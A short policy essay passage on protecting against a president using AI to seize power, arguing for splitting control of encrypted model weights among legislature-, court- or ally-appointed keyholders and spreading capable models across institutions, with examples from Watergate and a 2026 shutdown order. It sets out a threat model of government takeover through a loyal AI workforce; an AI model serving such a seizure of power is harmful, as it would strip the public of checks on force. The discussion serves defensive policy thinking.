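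Splitting control among several keyholders helps only if the president can't replace them. Two officers must act together to launch an American nuclear missile, which stops a rogue officer but not the president, who alone can give the order. In October 1973, President Nixon told the attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than comply, but the third in line carried out the order the same evening. The keys to an AI model's encrypted weights should therefore go to people appointed by the legislature, the courts or partner countries, though that may not stop a government from copying the weights while the model is running.

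The safeguards most likely to survive are those that spread capable models, and the power to refuse orders, among many people and institutions. If rival companies, the courts and the legislature all have good models of their own, a president can't gain much by taking control of one laboratory. Armies that buy AI from several suppliers, and keep people in charge of using force, would be harder to turn against the public. But rival companies aren't fully independent of the state. In June 2026 the Commerce Department got Anthropic's best models switched off in an evening, so these companies are a dependable check only if a court can quickly overturn such an order.

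All of these protections are much easier to set up before anyone needs them, because a president who already has a loyal AI workforce has no reason to give it up. Before that point, a governing party that expects to lose an election some day has good reason to limit what the next government can do.
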